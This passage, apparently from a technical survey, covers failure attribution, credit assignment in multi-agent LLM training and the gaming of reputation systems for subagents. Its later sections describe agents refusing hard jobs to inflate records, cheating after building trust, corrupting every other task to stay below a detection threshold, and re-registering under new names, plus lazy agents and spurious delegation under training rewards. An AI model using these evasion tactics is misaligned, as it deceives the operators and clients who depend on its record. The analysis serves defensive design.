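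The 2025 scores are now out of date. DeFA first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and has a model choose the decisive step. In one log, a subagent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, but an assistant overlooked a film when comparing them, and the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA identified the assistant's comparison as the decisive step, which matched the log's label.

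Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with simpler ways of using the same model, GLM-5.2. The table gives the percentage correct on Who&When and on a sample from its successor, Who&When Pro.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Judge one step at a time | 46.7 | 27.2 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
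| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

The links between steps account for much of the gain. When Deng and colleagues hid these links from the final judge but kept the same candidate steps, step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. But DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of logs with 33 to 130 steps, and operators most need help with long logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compared, so we don't yet know which method is best.

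Scores on Pro are higher partly because of how its logs were made. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. The cause of each failure is therefore known for certain, but an injected error may look out of place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Pro that give the injected errors away. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected and natural failures, it found that a classifier reading one turn at a time could tie with GPT-4.1, but only because better results on the injected errors made up for worse results on the natural ones.

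ReCast shows how large the difference can be. It trains a small network to score each step from the internal activations of a language model reading the log. After training on other logs from Pro, it found the right step in 91.4% of Pro's test logs. After training on a different dataset, it found the right step in 45.4% and 33.3% of logs in the two parts of Who&When. An operator should expect accuracy on real failures to be closer to these lower figures. Even Who&When may not be representative, because its decisive errors tend to come early, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), while those in the 486 hand-labelled failures of *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) often come in the middle or later.

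An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used DeFA to replace the failure analysis in a system that writes instructions for an agent based on its past runs. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points in the four settings they tried.

### Common kinds of failure

To prevent failures, an operator also needs to know which kinds are common. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 traces into 14 types in three categories, a classification known as MAST.

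| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

The largest category of failures concerns the system's design, so replacing the subagent that made the decisive error may not prevent the next failure. Problems with verification account for nearly a quarter of failures, but a search for the earliest error would rarely identify a checker as the cause. Cemri and colleagues raised success rates by clarifying agents' roles and improving verification.

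These shares come from 2025 systems and may not apply to teams of agents that belong to outsiders. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the agents in each MAST system shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and three of MAST's failure types don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Those three types, which include repeating steps, make up about 21% of MAST's failures.

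### Testing a suspected cause

A judge that only reads the log produces a hypothesis about what caused the failure. DoVer tests the hypothesis by changing the suspected instruction or plan and re-running the job from that point, much as an orchestrator can replace a message to measure its credit. Before testing, it splits the log into separate attempts wherever the team made a new plan, because each attempt may have failed for a different reason. It runs each correction three times. If the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little progress, Ma and colleagues count the hypothesis as refuted.

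Re-runs of tasks from Who&When tested 171 hypotheses that came from reading logs. They confirmed 27, partly confirmed 8 and refuted 31. In one refuted case, the judge's hypothesis was that a subagent had failed to find a data file, but the subagent had already opened it. Telling the subagent to open the file again made no difference.

The other 105 tests were inconclusive, often because a subagent couldn't do what the correction required. One subagent couldn't jump to the bottom of a web page or read PDFs. After Ma and colleagues fixed both problems, DoVer could solve three tasks whose tests had been inconclusive. An inconclusive test can therefore be a sign that a subagent lacks a tool, which changing the instructions wouldn't fix.

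A successful re-run doesn't prove what caused the failure. The correction may have given the agents a hint that would have helped them recover from a different mistake, and Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each repair the same run. The run may also have succeeded by luck. If an unchanged re-run succeeds 30% of the time, three re-runs with a useless correction still have a 22% chance of producing at least two successes, so the operator needs a few unchanged re-runs for comparison.

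Reading takes much less compute, since DeFA needs about nine model calls per log, while three re-runs may repeat most of a long job three times. The two methods work well together. On one part of TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in only 36% of logs but in its top five in 78%, so an operator can use such a method to shortlist steps and re-run only those.

Finding the error works better than correcting the work at the end. Ma and colleagues also had a model criticise the final answer and then either revise it or pass the criticism to the team for one more round. Neither method rescued any of 26 failed runs, whereas 17.6% of DoVer's re-runs on the same set of tasks succeeded. Ma and colleagues attribute the two methods' failure to the long and confusing stretch of log between the first error and the answer.

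### Different rules for success and failure

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, in which Yang and colleagues propose using the Shapley value for teams of language models, treats failed runs differently from successful ones. After a success, each agent receives its Shapley value, and a judge labels each of its messages +1, 0 or −1 according to whether the message fits the agent's overall contribution. A message then gets

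agent's credit × [1/k + λ × (label − average label)],

where k is the agent's number of messages and λ sets how much the labels matter. If an agent with a credit of 0.3 sent three messages with the labels +1, 0 and −1, and λ is 0.2, they get 0.16, 0.10 and 0.04.

After a failure, the team's score is zero, so the Shapley values also add up to zero and are of little use for finding who was at fault. The method instead looks for the first harmful message. A judge checks whether the run was still on track halfway through, then repeats the check within the half where it went wrong, so searching 16 messages takes about four checks. The judge then assesses the later messages separately, so that an agent that tried to repair the damage isn't penalised for another agent's error. For training, the method pairs the harmful message with a better alternative.

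The first harmful message may not be what made the run fail. Suppose message 2 of 8 is wrong, message 6 repairs the damage and message 7 introduces a new error. The judge finds the run off track at message 4, so the search continues in the first half and identifies message 2 as the cause. If the repair had come at message 4, the search would have identified message 7. Since the proposal is untested, nobody knows how often this would happen.

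### What wrong blame does to later assignments

Suppose coder A solves 90% of tasks when its instructions are correct, and coder B solves 80%. Each has attempted 100 tasks. The orchestrator gave A bad instructions for 20 of its tasks, which made them impossible, and gave B correct instructions for all of its tasks. A therefore solved 72 tasks and B solved 80.

If the orchestrator blames the coder for every failure, it records 72% for A and 80% for B, and sends the next 100 tasks to B. With correct instructions, B solves 10 fewer than A would have. If the orchestrator keeps giving bad instructions for a fifth of the tasks, B solves only 64, and the orchestrator may conclude that B has got worse too. It could keep switching between coders without correcting its instructions.

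If the orchestrator assigns blame correctly, it leaves out the 20 impossible tasks and records a success rate of 72 / 80 = 90% for A. If it recognises only 10 of its 20 bad instructions, A's rate is 72 / 90 = 80%, the same as B's. The orchestrator therefore has to recognise more than half of its own mistakes before it prefers A, the better coder.

When the cause of a failure is uncertain, the orchestrator can count part of the failure against the coder. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the instruction was at fault, the orchestrator can record half a failure. This works only if its probability estimates are accurate. An orchestrator that is always sure the coder was at fault will still record 72%.

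## Credit as a training signal

An orchestrator that has wrongly blamed a coder can correct its records and give that coder more work. A wrong judgment is harder to undo once a model has been trained on it, because training changes the model's weights and so affects every later task. If the planner and the coder run on the same model, an update meant for one also changes the other.

Training also needs a different kind of credit. Removal credit helps the orchestrator decide whether to keep a planner, but training compares the planner's possible actions with one another. Adding the same amount to every action's credit therefore makes no difference on average. Random errors in credit tend to average out over thousands of runs, but training reinforces a consistent error each time it occurs.

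### One reward for two agents

The simplest approach is to give every agent the team's result as its reward. Suppose a coder fixes 60% of bugs alone and 80% with a useful plan. The planner sends a useful plan half the time and an empty message the other half, so the team succeeds 70% of the time. Each agent's advantage is then the result minus 0.7. Four runs might go like this:

| Planner | Coder | Result | Advantage for both |
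|---|---|---|---|
| Useful plan | Follows the plan | 1 | +0.3 |
| Useful plan | Makes a typing error | 0 | −0.7 |
| Empty message | Finds the fault alone | 1 | +0.3 |
| Empty message | Finds the fault alone | 1 | +0.3 |

In the second run, the coder's error counted against a good plan. In the last two runs, the planner sent an empty message and got the same credit as the coder. The empty message averages +0.3 and the useful plan −0.2, so training on these four runs would teach the planner to send nothing. With two runs of each message, the empty one has the higher average 15% of the time and ties 39% of the time.

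Over many runs, the useful plan averages a shared reward of +0.1, against −0.1 for the empty message. But it takes about 40 runs of each message before the 20-point difference in success rate is twice its standard error. With three more agents, each of which independently ruins 30% of jobs, the difference shrinks to 7 points and the same test needs about 300 runs of each message.

The planner can also stop planning too early. Suppose that half of its first plans are useful and raise the coder's success rate to 80%, while the other half are misleading and lower it to 30%. The coder then succeeds 55% of the time with a plan and 60% without one, so training discourages planning before the planner has become good at it. The planner becomes a lazy agent, one that contributes almost nothing and gets equal credit. Zhang notes in the survey of orchestration traces that this problem occurs in language-model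 teams as well as in older multi-agent systems. More precise credit doesn't necessarily help, because the early plans are worse on average than no plan. The planner has to keep trying plans long enough to learn which ones work.

### Value decomposition and COMA

Researchers developed the classical methods in 2017 and 2018 for teams of small agents that played games. Value decomposition networks (VDN) assume that the team's expected reward, Q, is a sum of separate parts:

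Q_team = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

Here aᵢ is agent i's action, and Qᵢ depends only on that action and what the agent has observed. Training fits the sum of the Qᵢ to the team's reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest Qᵢ.

QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function f, which can also depend on the overall situation s:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

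The condition means that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The agents can then choose separately and still reach the combination with the highest value according to the function.

Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent a case where the right action depends on what a teammate is doing at the same moment. Suppose two coders working in parallel get a reward of 1 if they both store prices in dollars or both in cents, and 0 otherwise. Under VDN, the two matching combinations must have the same total value as the two mismatched ones, because both totals add up the same four numbers, but the real totals are 2 and 0. QMIX also fails, because if it gives dollars a higher value than cents for the first coder, it must value dollars at least as highly as cents even when the second coder uses cents. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent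 Collaboration*, consider QMIX's condition hard to justify for language, because the effect of a message depends heavily on its context.

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, makes a weaker assumption. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares an agent's action with the average of what that agent might have done:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with a′ in place of aᵢ).

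The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that the agent chooses a′. A critic, which sees the whole team during training, predicts Q. In the planner example, the average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. An accurate critic would give the useful plan 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 every time, even if the coder later made a typing error.

This requires a good critic and a short list of possible actions, but a 200-token message written with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. C3 instead samples a few alternatives to one message and re-runs the rest of the job with each. The critic tested against C3 ranked messages poorly. The classical methods also assume a fixed number of agents, while an orchestrator may create new ones during a job.

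### Comparing runs of the same task

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the critic altogether. It runs the same task several times and compares each result R with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

A = (R − μ) / σ.

If six of eight runs succeed, and success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the mean reward μ is 0.75 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. In the simplest multi-agent form, every message in a run gets that run's advantage, so teammates' actions still add noise to each agent's training signal.

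Another problem arises when agents take part in different runs. Suppose the other agents call a web search agent in only four of those eight runs, when they are unsure, and two of the four succeed. The search agent's advantages are then +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and −1.73, an average of −0.58. On balance, training discourages what it did, although its runs may just have been harder.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, correct this by giving each agent its own mean and standard deviation, calculated from the steps where it was active. For the search agent both are 0.5, so its successes get +1 and its failures −1. They prove that, apart from a correction they expect to be small, the shared baseline multiplies the average squared size of an agent's updates by

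(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the agent's own figures. Here the factor is (0.25 + 0.0625) / 0.1875 = 1.67, and with separate baselines it is always 1. Large, erratic updates can destabilise training.

Feng and colleagues tested this on maths, using a solver and a verifier, and on web research, using a verifier, a search agent and an answer agent. The agents shared one model in some teams and had separate models in others. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

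| Task and model | One agent, GRPO | Shared model: GRPO | Shared model: Dr. MAS | Own models: GRPO | Own models: Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS outperformed multi-agent GRPO in all eight comparisons. The reported 15.2% average gain on search is relative and comes mostly from one set-up, the 7B team with separate models. In that set-up, the team trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling the search agent. In the other three search set-ups, the gain was between 1 and 2.4 points. The 7B result still matters because it shows that a poor baseline can make a trained team much worse than a single agent.

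### Training on removal credit

Separate baselines put the agents' updates on a similar scale, but an agent that did nothing in a successful run still gets a positive advantage. Two methods address this by removing an agent and checking whether the result changes.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, in which a planner hands research questions to workers. All of them run on Qwen3-8B with different prompts. After a run, the method hides one worker's output and obtains a new answer. The worker's credit is the original score minus the new one. Its reward is

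0.9 × team result + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × share of valid tool calls.

If the team succeeds and all tool calls are valid, a worker whose output was essential gets 1.9 and one whose output made no difference gets 1.0. A worker that turned a right answer into a wrong one gets −0.8. SHARP then normalises each agent's rewards separately, as Dr. MAS does. SHARP is named after the Shapley value but measures only the effect of removing one worker at a time, so if two workers find the same decisive fact, neither gets credit for it.

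The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits. A planner with one essential worker gets the full amount, and adding a worker that makes no difference halves the planner's credit. This discourages the planner from adding useless subagents, but also from adding a second worker to check the first.

The developers trained the team on about 6,000 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and tested it on new MuSiQue questions and three other benchmarks. MATPO, the strongest competing method, also trains a planner and workers but gives them a shared reward.

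| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, GRPO | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| MATPO | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

SHARP's headline gain of 14.05% over multi-agent methods is relative to the average of four baselines, one of them untrained. Its lead over MATPO is 1.75 points. Its largest lead, on MuSiQue, is seven or eight questions out of 200, which could be luck. Measuring credit for every worker nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

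After training with SHARP, the share of workers that were useful by the removal test rose from 11% to about 13%, and the share that were harmful fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, but most workers still made no difference.

Removal credit can penalize a worker for being right, as one published example of a "harmful" worker shows. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team answered accordingly. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". Since the method labels the worker harmful, the verifier must have accepted that answer and rejected the correct one. Training on this run would make such corrections less likely.

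Li and colleagues' method, CCPO, uses a smaller team, in which a Thinker writes out reasoning about a maths problem and a Solver gives the answer. To measure the Thinker's credit, the Solver also answers without the Thinker's reasoning. If the Solver is right both times, the Thinker gets zero credit. The same test doesn't work for the Solver, because without the Solver the team has no answer. The Solver's reward instead combines the team's result with the result the Solver gets alone.

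Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the result of the Solver's separate attempt introduces no bias if that attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction also reduces noise if the result is a better baseline than zero. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average, so the proof doesn't show that CCPO is less noisy than GRPO with a shared reward.

With the GRPO training algorithm, CCPO beat the shared reward on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.0 to 2.2 points across all four base models. Results elsewhere were mixed. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, CCPO scored 10 to 15 points higher than the shared reward with three models and 12.5 points lower with the fourth. When OLMo 3 7B was trained with another algorithm, GSPO, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500 and the shared reward scored 87.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation.

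The small gains may partly reflect how little the Thinker contributes. When Li and colleagues removed it from three of the trained teams, accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. Credit for individual agents probably matters more in teams where some agents do much more useful work than others, but few researchers have tested this. In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang found 56 core methods for language models published by the end of July 2026, only four of them for multi-agent systems.

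### Rewarding the orchestrator for delegating

The orchestrator's decision to create a subagent also needs credit. *Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot, 2026) describes parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), a method that trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator learns from their reports as it would from a tool's output. Moonshot chose this partly to avoid dividing credit among the subagents, since whether the final answer is right doesn't show which of them did well. The drawback is that the subagents can't learn to work better with the orchestrator.

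The reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first term is a bonus for creating subagents, the second depends on the share of subagents that finish their subtasks, and the last, r_perf, measures the quality of the result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

The bonus for creating subagents addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. Suppose the orchestrator solves 70% of tasks alone but only 60% when it first delegates, though with practice delegating would solve 85%. If its only reward were 1 point per solved task, it would learn to stop delegating. A bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for delegating from 0.6 to 0.8, above the 0.7 it earns alone, so it keeps practising.

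But the same bonus can also reward the orchestrator for creating useless subagents, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. Suppose the orchestrator solves an easy task 95% of the time alone and 90% of the time when pointless subagents distract it. With the bonus, creating them earns an average reward of 0.90 + 0.2 = 1.10, compared with 0.95 for working alone. The finishing term is meant to prevent this by rewarding subtasks that subagents can complete, but an orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks, such as looking up today's date. Once the weights reach zero, creating the pointless subagents earns only 0.90 on average, so the orchestrator has a reason to stop.

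Moonshot also limits the length of a run by its critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 31 steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 15 reduces this to 16. Adding a useless subagent that takes 5 steps doesn't change the count toward the limit. An operator who pays for every token would need to add a penalty for total work, as ToolOrchestra's reward does.

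Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training. Zhang points out that Moonshot hasn't published enough about the data and the effect of each component for others to reproduce the result.

### Whether a subagent was worth creating

A single run shows what happened after the orchestrator created a subagent, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. Comparing many runs doesn't necessarily solve this, because the orchestrator may delegate mainly on hard tasks.

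Running the same task several times, as Moonshot does, keeps differences between tasks out of the comparison. But the runs can be compared only if some create a subagent and others don't. If the orchestrator creates one in 95% of runs, all eight runs will create one in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and those groups provide no evidence about the alternative. As the orchestrator becomes more consistent, fewer groups can show whether the other choice works better.

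Even when some runs in a group create a subagent and others don't, the runs may have diverged before that decision. For example, one orchestrator may have created a subagent because its own first search failed. To isolate the decision's effect, the harness has to re-run the job from the decision point with each choice, as C3 does with messages. Zhang notes that runs from the orchestrator's usual policy can't isolate this effect without further assumptions unless they cover both choices from the same point.

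The orchestrator decides when to create a subagent, which subagent to use, how to communicate with it, how to combine the results and when to stop. By early May 2026, Zhang had found no published method that explicitly trains the decision to stop.

### When agents have to help one another

The problems with shared rewards might suggest rewarding each agent for its own success instead. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, tested this with teams that have no orchestrator. Each team consists of copies of one model, which can send one another messages whenever they choose. A team that fails gets a reward of 0, and one that succeeds gets

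1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used.

A success that uses half the allowance is therefore worth 0.875. The method runs eight teams on each problem, compares them as GRPO does, and gives every token from a team the same advantage.

In the first task, each of four agents holds a number, and at least one agent has to submit the complete sorted list. Teams trained with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for submitting the right list itself, the success rate was 13%. An agent that sends its number helps only its teammates, so the agents increasingly waited for others to send first, and many ended up sending nothing. Training a model to imitate successful teams gave a success rate of 35%.

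Removal credit would add little here. The team fails if any one of the four numbers is missing, so after a success every agent would get full credit, much as it does with the shared reward. The agents need a reason to help, which the shared reward provides.

In the second task, agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones, because teammates' reports helped each agent find the exit. Without messages, the success rate fell by 19 percentage points and agents repeated about twice as much of one another's search.

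Jha and colleagues also compared these teams with the same number of independent agents, trained alone with matched budgets. Six communicating agents beat six independent ones by about 7 points. With four agents, the advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Avalon-M1, another 2026 system, trains its agents with a collective reward and has a built-in chief executive that hires specialists. Jha and colleagues say its results don't show that it outperforms independent attempts with a matched budget.

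The s3 results are good evidence that small teams can still learn to cooperate from a noisy shared reward. They come from two simple tasks, models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and one training run per condition. Maze teams that didn't first learn to imitate example runs had no significant advantage over independent agents.

### How far experiments are from deployed teams

The teams in these experiments are much smaller than the largest ones in use. Dr. MAS trained two or three agents, CCPO two and s3 four. Zhang puts most academic runs at 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reported up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. The next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls on one task, according to Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*. Jha and colleagues mention tens of thousands of agents working on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion.

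Training on jobs of this size takes a lot of compute. Eight runs of 4,000 tool calls each use 32,000 calls and yield a single comparison between runs. Measuring removal credit for 300 subagents would take up to 300 more answers per run.

Methods that work in small teams may also stop working in larger ones. Jha and colleagues tested their four-agent policy on bigger teams. With eight agents, it still succeeded more than twenty times as often as the imitation-trained policy, but every method struggled with sixteen. If an agent needs a report from each teammate, and each report arrives and gets used correctly 98% of the time, the agent has everything it needs 94% of the time in a team of four, 74% in a team of sixteen and 0.2% in a team of 300. An orchestrator can avoid some of these failures by designing jobs that don't depend on every report, but experiments with four agents provide little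 evidence about how well it would learn to do so.

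## How reputation scores are gamed and defended

An operator can train only the models it controls. When a subagent belongs to someone else, the orchestrator influences it mainly by deciding whether to hire it again, so the owner may try to raise the subagent's reputation score without improving its work.

### Reputation, trust and three kinds of record

Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history of reliability. They define trust as a particular delegator's private degree of belief that the agent will do a task within the stated limits and as the delegator intended. They also use "trust" for the level of belief a delegator requires before handing over a task, and it helps to keep the two meanings separate. Suppose an orchestrator believes that a coder has a 95% chance of fixing a typical bug correctly. If it requires 80% for bugs in the settings page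 and 99.9% for bugs in the payment system, it will give the coder the settings work but not the payment work, even though the coder's reputation is the same.

Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to build a reputation system. One is a permanent ledger that records, for each finished task, whether it succeeded, what resources it used, whether the agent met the deadline and other constraints, and how good the client thought the result was. Nobody can alter or delete an entry, so an agent's owner can't remove its failures. But false entries also remain, such as a failure that a client invents to damage a competitor's agent.

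Another design uses signed credentials for particular skills. An orchestrator with a legal document to translate looks for agents that hold a credential in legal translation from a reputable issuer, and ignores overall scores. Credentials are more precise than a single score, but the orchestrator has to decide which issuers to trust.

The remaining design scores how an agent works as well as what it produces. An agent earns marks for clear, sound reasoning and for following safety rules, so a coder that reached the right result in a dangerous way would lose marks. But an agent can learn to write convincing explanations, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what happened inside it.

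*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal with a useful list of designs and attacks. It reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that the designs would withstand the attacks.

### Easy jobs and small jobs

An agent that chooses its own jobs can improve its record by refusing the hard ones. Tomašev and colleagues give this as an example of gaming a ledger. Suppose agent P solves 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, agent Q solves 90% and 50%, and half the tasks offered are hard. If both accept every task, P's success rate is 57.5% and Q's is 70%. If P refuses every hard task, its rate rises to 95%.

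The orchestrator can compare agents on easy and hard tasks separately, so an agent that has done only easy tasks has no record on hard ones. But someone has to rate each task's difficulty before the work starts. Otherwise, an agent can explain away any failure by saying the task was hard.

It is better to log refusals without penalizing them. Counting them as failures seems simpler, but it lowers P's rate to 47.5%, and P can then raise its rate to 57.5% by attempting hard tasks that it expects to fail. The orchestrator spends resources on those attempts and no longer learns when P doubts its chances, which was probably the most useful information P could give it.

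An agent can also earn its score on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. Suppose it completes 50 jobs worth 1 each and fails one worth 100. By number of jobs, its success rate is

50 / 51 = 98%.

Weighted by value, it is

50 / (50 + 100) = 33%.

The weighted figure is a much better warning to the next client, but it doesn't help the client who lost 100, because both rates stood at 100% before that job. It also heavily penalizes an honest agent that fails one large job through bad luck, since that agent would need another 850 small successes to get back to 90%.

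To prevent the loss, the orchestrator has to limit what an agent can take on before it has proved itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of transactions for low-trust agents and requiring oversight of their work. Suppose the cap starts at 1 and doubles after every five successes. An agent then needs 35 successes before it can take a job worth 100. If it always takes the largest job allowed, it will have delivered work worth 635 by then, which makes stealing 100 much less attractive. However, an honest specialist that could have done the large job on its first day also has to complete 35 smaller jobs first.

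### Moving averages and slow updates

Several frameworks update reputation with a moving average, which gives recent results more weight than old ones. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* has the plainest version:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × latest score.

Reputation and score both run from 0 to 1. A higher smoothing constant λ makes reputation change more slowly. If an agent with a reputation of 0.8 scores 0 on its next task, its reputation falls to 0.72 when λ = 0.9 and to 0.40 when λ = 0.5.

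A slow average is less sensitive to luck, but it lets an agent cheat for longer before its reputation reflects the cheating. Suppose the orchestrator stops assigning tasks to agents whose reputation is below 0.7. The table compares an honest agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks with a cheat that builds up a perfect reputation and then fails every task.

| Smoothing constant λ | Share of the time the honest agent is below 0.7 | Failures before the cheat is below 0.7 |
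|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 4 |
| 0.98 | 1% | 18 |

No value of λ is good in both columns. The orchestrator can ease the trade-off by lowering the cheat's gain per job, since 18 failures on jobs worth 1 may be tolerable. A patient cheat can avoid the cut-off by deliberately ruining one job in five and doing the rest well, because its reputation will then look just like the honest agent's.

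*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) adds two penalties to the moving average. One grows with the agent's overall failure rate. The other depends on a suspicion score for its latest tasks, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines failure, poor quality, failed checks, lateness and a poor match between the agent's skills and the task. In the paper's security test, an agent was barred from further work once its average suspicion score over its last five tasks reached 0.65.

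The test simulated 19 honest agents and three bad ones scripted to behave well until round 30. The agent that then corrupted all its work lasted 2 more rounds, the one that corrupted 70% lasted 11, and the one that corrupted 60% lasted 20. The system removed no honest agents. In separate simulations, lengthening the window from 3 tasks to 20 raised the average delay in catching bad agents from about 6 rounds to 48. With the threshold lowered to 0.35, the system caught bad agents in about 7 rounds but had a false-removal rate of 13%. At 0.55 or above, it made no false removals, but the delay reached about 16 rounds.

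Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that none of the bad agents adapted to the threshold, and the published settings suggest that adapting would be easy. An agent that corrupted every other task would never have more than three bad results among its last five. Even if each of those got the maximum suspicion score of 1, the average would be only slightly above 0.6, so the agent could keep corrupting half its tasks indefinitely without reaching the threshold.

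The benefit in ordinary use is also uncertain. When Kumal and colleagues added reputation to a system that assigned tasks by skill alone, the success rate rose from 89.1% to 90.4%. This gain could be due to chance, because there were only five runs and results varied by about 2 points between them. The full system, which also balanced workloads and used incentives and the suspicion score, reached 93.3%.

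A faster average doesn't help with faults nobody has noticed yet. If a coder hides a flaw that surfaces a month later, its reputation stays high for that month whatever λ is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent put down a deposit before it starts. The client then has a fixed period in which to challenge the work by putting down a matching sum, and a panel settles disputes that software can't resolve. If a fault surfaces after that period, the agent keeps its deposit but still loses reputation. The deposit ties up honest agents' money, and a client that can't afford the matching sum can't challenge the work.

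### Starting again under a new name

All these penalties apply to a name, so an agent could escape them by registering under a new one. In DART and in *DRF*, the reputation framework by Lou and colleagues, new agents start with a reputation of 0.5. DART's worst agent had fallen to 0.057 by the time it lost access, so a new name would have restored most of the reputation it had lost. DART's design includes a registration deposit, which could make new names expensive, but the experiments didn't test whether it would.

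Cryptographic identities don't stop one owner from registering more than once. In the blockchain system described in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent generates its own key, and the registration contract checks that the agent's address isn't already in use. A signature can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys have different owners.

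Friedman and Resnick analysed the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, many players meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can take a new name at any time. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation.

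Suppose an agent earns a profit of 5 per job and can gain an extra 20 by cheating once, after which nobody will hire it under that name. If newcomers also earn 5 per job, the agent can cheat, take a new name and keep earning 5, so it ends up 20 ahead. Now suppose newcomers earn only 3 on each of their first ten jobs. An agent that takes a new name then loses 2 on each of those jobs, or 20 in total, which cancels the gain. A larger reduction in newcomers' earnings would make cheating a net loss.

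An honest newcomer loses the same 20 because the orchestrator can't distinguish it from a returning cheat. If the operator instead charged an entry fee of 20 and treated newcomers well from the start, an agent whose owner expects only three jobs, for a total profit of 15, would stay away. Friedman and Resnick also recognised that a fee keeps out participants who have little to gain.

This conflicts with the usual advice to give new subagents a chance. In the earlier example, the upper confidence bound's bonus for uncertainty let a new coder fail ten tasks in a row, which is reasonable if the coder is new. But if names are free, a cheating agent can collect the bonus again each time it registers, and ruin ten tasks per name. DRF has this problem because it selects agents with the same kind of bonus. An orchestrator in an open market should therefore try newcomers on small jobs or copies of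 real ones, where the most they can waste is the trial itself.

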